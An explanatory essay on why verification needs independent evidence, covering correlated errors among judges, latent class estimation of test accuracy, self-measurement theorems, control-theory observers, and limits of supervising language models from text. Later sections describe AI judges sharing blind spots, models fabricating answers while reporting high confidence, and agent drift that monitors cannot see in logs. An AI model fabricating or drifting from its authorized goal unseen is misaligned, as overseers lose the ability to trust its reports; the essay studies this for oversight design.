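The upper limit holds because two judges cannot share more errors than the better one makes. The lower limit is above zero only for poor judges, whose error rates add up to more than 100%. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other 60%, both must accept at least 30% of them. For the judges with error rates of 10% and 5%, the share of false claims that both accept can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Even if we exclude pairs that err together less often than chance would predict, the range is 0.5% to 5%, so the same two error rates allow a tenfold difference in how many false claims get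 past both judges.

When both judges are wrong together in 0.5% of cases, the less accurate judge exposes nine tenths of the better judge's errors by disagreeing. If that rate rises to 5%, he exposes none of them, although his own accuracy hasn't changed.

The formula also shows why an overseer should not choose a checker for diversity alone. Suppose the first judge accepts 10% of false claims, and the overseer can pair him with either of two colleagues. One accepts 5% of false claims, and her errors have a correlation of 0.4 with his. The other accepts 35%, with errors uncorrelated with his. The rate of false agreement is 3.1% with the similar colleague and 3.5% with the diverse one. Correlation measures only the overlap beyond chance, and a judge who accepts many false claims will accept many of the same ones as any other judge by chance. The error version of the claim is therefore about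 the total overlap, which an overseer can reduce by finding either a more accurate checker or a more different one.

With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20 of 100 errors, and any two of them both miss 10. Every pair may share the same 10, so that all three checkers miss them, or each pair may share a different 10, so that at least one checker catches each error. The individual rates and pairwise correlations are identical in the two cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this to systems that vote among several models or route each question to one of them. Such a system cannot be right when every model is wrong, so the rate at which all the models fail together limits its accuracy, and that rate has to be measured directly.

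### The effective number of judges

Many panels average their members' scores, and for these there is a convenient summary of how much the extra members contribute. Suppose k judges make errors of the same typical size, and every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of the panel's average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The average of n fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

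n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges, n, equals the panel size, k, when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. If their errors have a positive correlation ρ, n cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is. For example, a thousand judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent judges.

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) applies this to a grant panel that grows from three members to twelve. If the members trained together and their biases correlate at 0.9, the twelve remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. But the random variation in their average score, from things like a judge's mood that day, falls to 0.29 of a single member's. The scores therefore become much steadier but stay almost as biased, and an observer could easily mistake the steadiness for accuracy.

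The formula for the effective number of judges assumes that all judges have equal variances and that all pairs of judges are equally correlated. Sometimes this makes little difference. For a panel of nine language models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of 2.18, and 2.16 by a method that does not assume equal correlations. But a panel of eight near-copies and one outsider could have the same average correlation as a uniform panel, and the outsider would then deserve far more weight than the formula gives it.

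The formula also covers only errors that vary from one panel to another. In Arbuzov's model, averaging leaves a bias common to every possible judge unchanged, so if every qualified reviewer overrates fashionable topics, even a panel of uncorrelated reviewers will overrate them. Because the formula describes averages, it does not give the chance that every judge accepts the same false claim, which is the quantity that matters when a decision requires a unanimous pass.

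### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All of these calculations use error rates on false claims, and measuring those rates seems to require someone who knows which claims are false. Doctors have long had the same difficulty with new diagnostic tests. Many diseases have no gold standard, meaning a reference test accurate enough to treat as the truth, so doctors can only compare one imperfect test with another. Statisticians responded with latent class analysis, which treats each patient's true condition as a hidden variable and infers the accuracy of the tests from the pattern of agreement among them.

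Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both without knowing who is sick. Their method applies both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. The results sort each population into four groups: positive on both tests, positive on the first only, positive on the second only, and negative on both. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three separate numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of sick people in each population. The method needs two populations because one would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

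Even with enough numbers, the method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the tests are conditionally independent given whether a person is sick.

In geometric terms, each possible table of results is a point in space, and the two observed tables determine a straight line. Moving along the line changes only the share of sick people. One point on the line is the table for a population in which everyone is sick, and another is the table for a population in which everyone is healthy. The two tests must be independent in both of those tables, and only two points on the line have that property, so finding them gives the error rates.

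The calculation does not show which of the two points is the sick population. Tests that are wrong 3% of the time produce the same tables as tests that are wrong 97% of the time if the sick and the healthy are swapped. Hui and Walter choose between the solutions using prior knowledge that the standard test is better than guessing. So even when every assumption holds, the verdicts alone do not determine how accurate the tests are. A small amount of outside information is still needed, as the anchor version requires.

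Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%.

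The agreement is good, but all 362 patients had the disease, so it supports only the estimates of missed cases. The false-positive rates remained unchecked, and they are open to doubt. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test", but these were two skin tests on the arms of the same people. Only 14 people in the school district were positive on both. If a few of them had skin that reacted to both tests for a reason other than the disease, the method would have counted them as sick and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

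An overseer could use the same method on two model judges and two batches of answers, one from a strong system and one from a weak one. The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates on both batches, but the strong system's mistakes may well be harder to spot, which would make the rates differ.

### Three tests and one population

Three tests make the second population unnecessary. They have eight possible combinations of results, and the shares of people with each combination add up to one, so they supply seven separate numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who are sick and, for each test, its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and its false-positive rate. Hui and Walter give the general condition for having at least as many numbers as unknowns, which is that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations. This works out to two populations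 for two tests and one for three. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived an explicit solution for three tests.

The solution starts from how often two tests are positive together beyond what chance would produce. Let c₁₂ be the share of people positive on both tests 1 and 2, minus the product of the shares positive on each. Let π be the share of people who are sick, and let d₁ be test 1's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. If the tests are conditionally independent, the disease is the only thing that connects them, and

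c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

The other pairs obey the same rule. Multiplying two of these quantities and dividing by the third cancels everything about tests 2 and 3:

C₁ = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = π(1 − π)d₁²

The share of sick people comes from comparing how strongly all three tests go together with how strongly the pairs do. If p₁ is now the share of people who test positive on test 1, the accuracy of that test follows:

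sensitivity = p₁ + √C₁ × √((1 − π)/π)

false-positive rate = p₁ − √C₁ × √(π/(1 − π))

A useless test's results are unrelated to those of the others, so its C₁ is zero and its sensitivity and false-positive rate both equal p₁. The more closely a test agrees with the others, the higher its estimated sensitivity and the lower its estimated false-positive rate.

The formulas therefore treat all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a judge decides each claim by flipping a coin, and two copies repeat its verdicts. The three always agree, so the formulas give each a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. They would give the same scores to Goldman's guru and his followers.

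### Two sets of error rates for the same data

Pepe and Janes tested the method on a less extreme case. They used data from 666 subjects who had three tests for hearing impairment as well as a gold standard result. They first ignored the gold standard and estimated everything from the three tests, assuming independence. Then they used the gold standard to calculate the true values.

| | Estimated, assuming independence | True |
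|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects impaired | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity | 84% | 66% |
| Test 1: false-positive rate | 13% | 40% |
| Test 2: sensitivity | 76% | 63% |
| Test 2: false-positive rate | 13% | 36% |
| Test 3: sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Test 3: false-positive rate | 31% | 54% |

The method overestimated the accuracy of three mediocre tests. It gave each of the 207 subjects who were positive on all three a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% of them were, so the tests had unanimously misdiagnosed about 76 people. Among subjects who were negative on all three, the method estimated that fewer than 1% were impaired, but the true figure was 23%.

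The investigators could not have detected the problem from the test results. The solution that assumes independence has seven adjustable numbers and seven to match, and it reproduces the observed results exactly. The true error rates also reproduce them, once one allows for the tests' tendency to err together. A larger study would measure the same eight proportions more precisely, but both explanations would still fit. In statistical terms, the error rates are not identifiable from the verdicts without assuming independence, and the verdicts of three tests are not enough to check that assumption. The published version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

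Conditional independence often fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for this. Tests may measure the same substance in the body, and severe cases may be easier for every test to detect. Model judges could easily have both problems, since they may rely on the same superficial signs of quality and may all notice glaring mistakes more easily than subtle ones.

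### What modelling the dependence can rescue

An analyst who suspects that tests share errors can include the dependence in the model. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) used simulated data to test how much this helps. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with the results of five tests given to 500 people, and analyzed each dataset in several ways. Four of the tests were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected people. The fifth was a laboratory culture that had errors of its own and was almost never positive in a healthy person.

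The analysis's 95% intervals for the culture's specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) contained the true value in only 8% of the datasets when the analysis wrongly assumed independence, but in 97% when it allowed for dependence among infected people.

The damage was mainly to the results for the culture, the one independent test. This probably happened because when all four blood tests missed an infected person, the analysis treated their agreement as proof of health and counted the culture's correct positive as a false alarm. A panel of similar model judges could make an accurate independent judge look wrong in the same way. If an overseer then dropped that judge, none of the remaining judges could detect the panel's shared errors.

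The simulation was a favorable case because the successful analysis was built on correct assumptions about which tests shared errors and how. With real data, analysts have to choose those assumptions themselves. Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed results from 320 feverish patients at a hospital in Thailand, where doctors had used five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. An analysis that allowed the blood tests to share errors only among infected patients put the culture's sensitivity at 60%. Allowing shared errors only among uninfected patients gave 74%, and allowing them in both groups gave 67%. The last model predicted the data best, but only slightly better than the other two.

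It is often impossible to choose among such models by how well they fit. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that the estimates change with the dependence a model assumes, yet competing models are generally almost impossible to tell apart. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, also found problems with the statistical tests meant to reveal when the independence model is wrong.

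Some statisticians are less worried about shared errors. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when another patient trait had a moderate effect on both tests. Where there was bias, adding a term for the dependence worked well. Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Latent class estimates can therefore be useful if the shared errors are modest, but the verdicts alone may not show whether they are.

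According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd found that if even a small percentage of cases have a gold-standard result, the estimates hardly depend on which dependence structure the analyst assumes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that estimating and correcting a model judge's errors requires some human-labelled answers. The *Transport-Safe Evaluation* paper adds that the labelled cases must cover the kind of material the judge will assess, and recommends auditing a random sample.

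The sample can be quite small. In the opening example, two checkers with a shared blind spot pass about 950 answers, of which about 50 are wrong. Two checkers with independent errors pass about 901, of which one is wrong. An auditor who examines 100 passed answers at random would expect to find about five errors in the first case and probably none in the second. If the blind spot exists, the chance that all 100 are correct is less than 1%. Labeling these 100 answers spares the auditor an untestable assumption that relying on the checkers' verdicts alone would require.

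### What contradictions can certify

Some conclusions about judges' accuracy require neither labels nor the assumption that their errors are independent. If two judges disagree on 60 of 100 true-or-false claims, one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 60 errors between them and cannot both be more than 70% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by working out every set of scores logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, including those in which their errors are correlated. But when two judges agree on everything, both could be always right, always wrong, or anything in between.

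Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors even where judges agree. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and show the judges each claim separately. For example, one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and its complement is that 61 is larger. A judge who accepts both must be wrong about one, and an observer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two judges each accept both claims, they have made the same error, whichever claim is false.

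The consistency floor, CF, is the share of pairs in which both judges accept both claims. Every such pair contains a shared error, so false agreement must be at least CF. Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and CF is 6%. An observer who doesn't know which claims are true can still be certain of those 6 shared errors, whatever the judges have in common.

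The other 4 errors involve what Gorbett and colleagues call a flip, in which a judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. In the example, a judge who flips says that 61 is larger than 72 and denies that it is smaller, so both answers are wrong but consistent with each other. If both judges flip the same pair, their verdicts look exactly like those of two judges who are both right. In mixed cases, one judge accepts both claims and the other flips. An observer can see that the first judge has made a mistake, but not that the second shares it.

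A short argument shows that no cleverer analysis of the verdicts can do better. Consider one pair at a time. If both judges accept both claims, there is a shared error whichever claim is false. If they have only one accepted claim in common, there is a shared error if that claim is false and none if it is true, and the verdicts fit both possibilities. If they have no accepted claim in common, there is no shared error. Without further assumptions, then, the verdicts show only that

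CF ≤ FA ≤ U

where U is the share of pairs in which the judges accept at least one claim in common. If that happened in 95 of the 100 pairs in the example, an observer could conclude only that false agreement lies between 6% and 95%. Collecting more verdicts would not narrow the range, because for each pair with just one accepted claim in common, one can exchange the labels "true" and "false" without changing anything the observer sees.

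The floor works even if both judges are copies of one model, so it is another case against the strict version, although it reveals only some of their errors. It relies on one fact from outside the judges' verdicts, that exactly one claim in each pair is true. Such pairs are easy to get wrong. For example, "The shop is open on Monday" and "The shop is closed on Monday" are both true of a shop that opens only in the morning, so two judges who correctly accept both would appear to share an error.

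A low floor is also weak evidence that two judges share few errors. If developers train judges to answer complementary claims consistently, the floor falls toward zero, but the training may only have turned contradictions into flips. In the example, the judges could start rejecting the true claim in each of the 6 contradictory pairs while still accepting the false one. They would then be wrong more often than before, but their false agreement would still be 10% and their consistency floor would be zero.

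## What a system can observe about itself

In physics and engineering, a system's dynamics are the rules by which its state changes over time. Several theorems in those fields, and some older ones in logic, limit what a system can find out about itself. Most of them limit outside observers as well. They are still the closest thing to a proof that verification must be independent, and some writers on AI safety present them as a proof.

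### An observer inside the system

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system evolves deterministically or partly by chance.

An observer has to store what he learns in his own physical state, such as his brain or notebook. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by noting that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole he belongs to. Suppose a room consists of five switches, three of which are the observer's memory. The room has 32 possible states but the memory has only 8, so each state of the memory is compatible with four states of the room. The observer can record one of the other two switches, but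 this uses memory that could have held something else.

Counting doesn't work for systems with infinitely many states, but a similar argument does. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both and must reach the same conclusion. The theorem requires at least one such pair, which exists whenever the observer is only part of the system.

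Breuer's theorem does not apply to someone outside the room, but if his dial has only eight marks, he can't distinguish 32 states either. This difficulty comes from too little capacity, so a verifier with a completely different design can have it too.

Ordinary checks do not need to distinguish every state. Many computers check their own files with a checksum, a short number that the computer calculates when it saves a file and again when it reads the file back. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so many different files share each one. But if damage scrambles a file at random, the chance that the checksum still matches is only about 1 in 4.3 billion. The check is therefore excellent for this kind of error, even though the computer cannot distinguish all its own states.

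### Devices that infer one another

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved related results about prediction, observation and memory. The results hold whatever the laws of physics are and however much a device can compute. They assume only that the device is part of the universe about which it draws conclusions.

Wolpert gave a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Let u stand for a possible history of the whole universe. An inference device consists of a setup X(u), such as the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion Y(u), which is either yes or no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with that setup

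Y(u) = yes if and only if Γ(u) = γ

Wolpert's first theorem is that no device can infer everything, because none can infer the opposite of its own answer. If someone asks a device "Will you answer no?", both answers are wrong. The theorem counts against Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which would know the present completely enough to predict the whole future. Building more such intellects, with an overseer to pick the right one for each question, does not help, because the team and its overseer together form one device, to which the theorem also applies.

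Wolpert's second theorem proves that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

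This is poor support for the strict version of the claim, which forbids shared input, shared origin and coupling. Distinguishability is a form of independence, and the proof needs it because both questions must be able to occur in the same history. Devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other. The theorem also allows one-way inference, so a verifier may be able to infer a system that cannot infer the verifier. In a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

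Neither theorem has much bearing on approximate checking. Wolpert's definition requires the right answer in every possible history, so a device that is right 99.9% of the time does not meet it. Also, the question that a device cannot answer correctly depends on the device's own answer, unlike most questions. For example, an inspector's report does not affect whether a bridge will hold tomorrow's traffic unless somebody acts on the report.

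Other results of this kind explicitly apply to outside observers. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) consider the physical standards, such as a meter stick, that a system uses to give meaning to its measurements. They prove that a system cannot use such a standard to work out everything the standard does, because describing the standard takes more information than the standard can read. They conclude that systems cannot, in general, test their models of themselves. But they also prove, in the same theorem, that a system cannot work out everything that a standard in any other system does. For classical systems, they derive the theorem from Moore's result that no finite series of measurements of limited precision can determine what function a black box computes, a limit that applies to an outside tester who sees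 only inputs and outputs.

*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies a toy universe of classical particles in which observers are themselves made of particles. An observer learns about an object through a physical interaction that correlates his record with the object's state. If he has only partial knowledge of his measuring instrument's state beforehand, he can learn at most half of the object's variables, even if his record includes every detail of his own state. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), which introduced the toy universe, had suggested that direct access to one's own full state would remove the limit. The later paper finds that a limit remains if the observer must be able to repeat the measurement and get the same result.

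No process in this toy universe can make the instrument's starting state more certain than it was. A measurement therefore depends on earlier information that it cannot supply. This fits the anchor version, which requires evidence from outside the system somewhere in the chain of checks, although a toy model is weak evidence about real instruments.

### What an engineer's observer needs

Control engineers have a more practical theory of what one can learn about a system from partial evidence. To them, an observer is an algorithm that estimates unmeasured quantities from measured ones. For example, a phone estimates its remaining battery charge from voltage and current. The standard design, which David Luenberger described in 1964, runs a copy of the system's dynamics and corrects it with measurements.

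Suppose a machine has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that are both supposed to stay at zero and do not affect each other. If nobody intervenes, x₁ grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and x₂ by a factor of 1.1. A sensor measures x₁, but nothing measures x₂. The observer keeps an estimate of each, x̂₁ and x̂₂, and updates them as follows:

new x̂₁ = 1.2 x̂₁ + 0.9 (x₁ − x̂₁)

new x̂₂ = 1.1 x̂₂

The terms with 1.2 and 1.1 copy the machine's dynamics. The remaining term corrects the first estimate by 0.9 times the gap between the sensor's reading and the estimate, and engineers call the 0.9 the gain. Subtracting the estimates from the true values shows what happens to the errors:

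new error in x̂₁ = (1.2 − 0.9) × old error = 0.3 × old error

new error in x̂₂ = 1.1 × old error

If x₁ is 10 and the observer's estimate is 9, the next true value is 12 and the next estimate is 11.7. One step later they are 14.4 and 14.31. The error shrinks from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09, even though x₁ keeps growing.

The estimate of x₂ never converges to the true value. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and its estimate starts at 0, the estimate stays there while the true value grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Cutting the initial error to a tenth would delay this growth by only about 24 steps.

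A system is observable if a finite record of its measurements determines its whole state. This machine is not observable, because x₂ does not affect the readings. A weaker condition, detectability, requires only that any part of the state not revealed by the measurements decays to zero on its own. If x₂ shrank by a factor of 0.9 at each step, an error of 0.01 would fall to about 0.00005 after 50 steps, and the machine would be detectable but not observable. With a growth factor of 1.1 it is neither, and no choice of gain can stop an error in x₂ from growing.

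One sensor can be enough for both quantities if they are connected. Suppose x₂ affects x₁, so that the new x₁ is 1.2 x₁ + 0.5 x₂. If the sensor reads 10 and then 12.5, x₁ alone would have reached only 12, so x₂ must have been 1. The machine is therefore observable, but the observer must know its growth factor to do this calculation.

An observer with different dynamics would do worse. In the original example, suppose the observer uses 1.1 instead of 1.2 for the measured quantity and keeps the same gain. Its estimate settles at 10% below the true value. The strict version would count the correct copy of the dynamics as a defect, even though that copy brings the error to zero. An engineer could discover the wrong factor because the gap between the estimate and the sensor's reading never closes.

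Observers for more complicated systems follow the same pattern. *Gradient-like observers for invariant dynamics on a Lie group* (2008) shows that, for a class of systems that includes rotating bodies, any observer with an internal model of the system splits into two parts, one that moves in step with the system and one that makes corrections. An observer has an internal model here if, given the exact starting state and exact measurements, it would follow the system's path exactly. *Synchronous Models and Fundamental Systems in Observer Design* (2025) defines an internal model through a map that turns every possible run of the observer into a possible run of the system. This relation goes only one way, so the system need not contain a model of the observer.

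According to control theory's internal model principle, a controller that successfully regulates a system must, under certain conditions, reflect that system's dynamics. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) warns that this "model" may be only a correspondence between the behavior of the controller and the behavior of the whole system, including the controller, with no separate mechanism that represents anything. So the principle does not show that every good checker must contain a copy of what it checks.

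The observer needs the measurement. If somebody unplugs the sensor, the observer becomes a simulation, and its error in x₁ grows by 1.2 at each step. A second simulation with the same equations and starting values will agree with it perfectly, however far both have drifted from the machine. A simulation by an unrelated team would also have no information about the machine's actual state. When an estimate is being assessed, the sensor reading provides evidence that does not come from the estimate itself, as the anchor version requires.

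### Supervisors who see only text

Mason and Anand want verification to use a separate channel because of two theorems about language models whose supervisors see only text. In the first, someone asks a model what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if there is no such researcher. A model that sees only the question has the same probability of each response in both cases. It therefore can't be honest 90% of the time in both, because it would have to give each response at least 90% of the time, and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

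The arithmetic is right, but the theorem assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. Developers train models on text from the actual world, so a model from a world with a famous Yamamoto study would have different weights and could answer differently. The theorem applies best to facts that left no trace in the training data. It also describes a limit on what the model can know, and its proof does not involve a supervisor.

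The second theorem adds a supervisor and lets the model read retrieved documents. The supervisor rewards the model's answers but can do only a limited amount of checking. If an answer would take more checking than that, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer, and gives the same reward whether the answer is true or invented. Mason and Anand conclude that training on these rewards cannot teach the model to give the answer when it is true and decline when it would be inventing it.

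The model may behave differently in the two cases even though the rewards are identical, because it may see different documents in each and the supervisor can check many easier answers. If training on those easier answers leads the model to decline whenever its documents don't contain the answer, it may do the same on questions whose answers nobody can check. But the theorem shows that the model can't learn the difference from the rewards for the uncheckable answers.

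Mason and Anand also prove that adding judges does not help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on, because processing a text cannot add information about the world that the text lacks. The proof does not cover judges who ask further questions, or later judges who go back to the original material or look at what the model retrieved. Most good reviewers do at least one of these things.

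Mason and Anand propose giving the supervisor the entropy of the model's token probabilities along with the text of its answer. Before a language model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is close to zero if the model gives one token a 99% chance, and high if many tokens are about equally likely. They expect the probabilities to be more spread out when the model is making something up.

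They tested this on four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none, such as questions about fictional diseases. They scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random question with no answer above a random question with a known one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Entropy had a pooled AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length and at most 0.70 for combinations of text features. In five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

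They then used each signal to decide which answers to verify, and replaced the fabrications they found with a refusal to answer. Without verification, 75.8% of the responses were right.

| How answers were chosen for verification | 10% verified | 20% verified | 30% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus looking up citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

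Verifying a random 30% of the answers would give about 83% accuracy if every error found were corrected. Entropy helps considerably, but its advantage over counting words is only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. The supervisor uses entropy or word count only to choose which answers to check, and the corrections come from checking those answers against what is true.

The supervisor could also learn more from text than the theorems might suggest. When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were, the models reported the highest confidence in their fabrications, giving an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72, but could not rely on this method if developers trained the models to report less confidence in their fabrications.

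Entropy is an odd choice for an independent channel because it comes from the same weights and computation as the answer. Mason and Anand trust it because, under ordinary training, a model cannot adjust its probabilities without also changing what it says. They are concerned with coupling, since they want a signal free of training pressure, and they leave open whether training aimed at the signal could corrupt it. Probes that read a model's internal activations also depend on being free of training pressure.

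Entropy also fails to detect invented citations. A model can fluently produce a plausible author and year, so invented citations have lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand handle these by looking the citation up, which provides evidence from outside the model. The model's operator can also withhold its probabilities, leaving an outside auditor with only the text.

### Records that fit two histories

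Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *The Ineliminable Anchor* about AI agents that work through long tasks. They ask whether an agent has drifted, meaning that it no longer pursues the goal that people authorized. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to update service A, and the agent reaches its target through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. If the alias secretly points to service B, the agent updates the wrong service. Its code, inputs and logs can be identical whether the alias points to A or B.

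The general result assumes that two runs, one with drift and one without, can produce identical records, and that the monitor sees only the record. The monitor must then give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not change this, however they were built or trained.

The argument depends almost entirely on the first assumption. Li and colleagues say that engineers have to establish it for each deployment, because an outside goal does not automatically create such a pair of runs. If the record determines the verdict, as it can when the task is to produce a program that compiles, a monitor inside the system may be enough. Otherwise, a correct verdict requires extra evidence that distinguishes the runs. Li and colleagues state that a correct verdict is possible if and only if no two runs with the same record and the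 same extra evidence require different verdicts. For the coding agent, an authenticated identity for the service would be enough extra evidence.

Fabricated citations are a common example. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found references to nonexistent works in roughly one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. An invented reference can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, so a reviewer who reads only the paper may miss it. A second reviewer from a rival laboratory would miss it too, but a student with access to a library catalogue could find it.

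This is the clearest formal support for the anchor version, but it doesn't support the strict one, because a monitor with the same weights as the agent could give the right verdict if it had the missing evidence. Without that evidence, even an unrelated monitor could not. The title of Li and colleagues' paper calls human judgment an ineliminable requirement, which goes further than the proof, since the missing evidence could come from a database or a sensor. Their case for human judgment depends on a separate claim, that only people or institutions have the authority to decide what the agent's goal should be.

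Li and colleagues also ask how often outside evidence has to arrive. If each step of a task is right with probability at least p, given that all the earlier steps were right, then L steps are all right with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the checks can be at most

L* = ln τ / ln p

steps apart, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that allows 13 steps. It is the same problem as the engineer's unmeasured quantity, where small errors build up until a measurement corrects them. Making each step more reliable lengthens the interval, and at p = 0.99 it rises to 68 steps.

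### Appeals to undecidability

The broadest arguments against self-verification come from logic. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case and always finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a program will halt. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that contains a copy of H, runs it on D, and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about D. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

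Spivack's *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* applies the same reasoning to AI. It shows that no system that can run programs and represent its own computations can have a self-certifier that always gives a correct yes or no about what the system does. If such a certifier existed, encoding a question about its own answer would lead to a contradiction. Spivack concludes that overseers need diverse external evaluation, and says his theorem "does not constrain what external verification can achieve".

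His theorem may not constrain outside verifiers, but Turing's and Rice's do. Turing's proof holds wherever H runs and whoever wrote it, because D needs only a copy of H's code. Li and colleagues prove the same for goal drift. They imagine systems that each pursue an authorized goal while simulating some program, and switch to another goal if that program halts. A verifier that could always tell whether such a system would keep its goal forever could also solve the halting problem. Putting the verifier outside the system, or combining several verifiers, does not change this. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to prefer an independent verifier to one built from the same parts.

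Spivack adds that diverse evaluators are necessary for improvement, because evaluators that catch exactly the same problems catch no more together than one does alone. This reason is true by definition and does not depend on undecidability. It supports the error version, which requires only that the verifier not fail on the same cases as the system. Even two copies of one model can catch different problems if only one has access to a compiler.

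Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that outside supervisors have the same problem. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, so the chain never ends in an unconditional guarantee. But this argument covers only supervisors that can judge any such system, whatever it does. To certify one program, a verifier may only need to check a proof that the program's designers supply, and a proof checker can be very small.

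The undecidability theorems leave a lot of room for practical verification. They rule out a single method that is correct and always gives an answer for every program in a broad class. A method that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be correct whenever it gives a definite answer, and engineers can write programs in a restricted style that is easy to check. Li and colleagues point out that simulating their drifting systems is enough to check them over a fixed number of steps.

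Real computers are also finite. A machine with 100 bits of memory and no further input has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, so it must start repeating itself within that many steps. A larger computer could determine everything it will ever do by simulating it, but at a billion steps a second this might take 40 trillion years. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the behavior of one fixed finite system is decidable, but objects that deciding it can take impossibly long. He also argues that a system that keeps modifying itself would need a guarantee covering every finite form it might take, and that no algorithm can provide one. The larger computer's advantage comes from having more memory, and would be the same if both machines had the same designer.

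People also cite Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, under which a consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as proof that a system cannot establish its own reliability. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be very weak evidence. In standard logic an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, just as Thomas Reid's dishonest man would also have said that he was honest.

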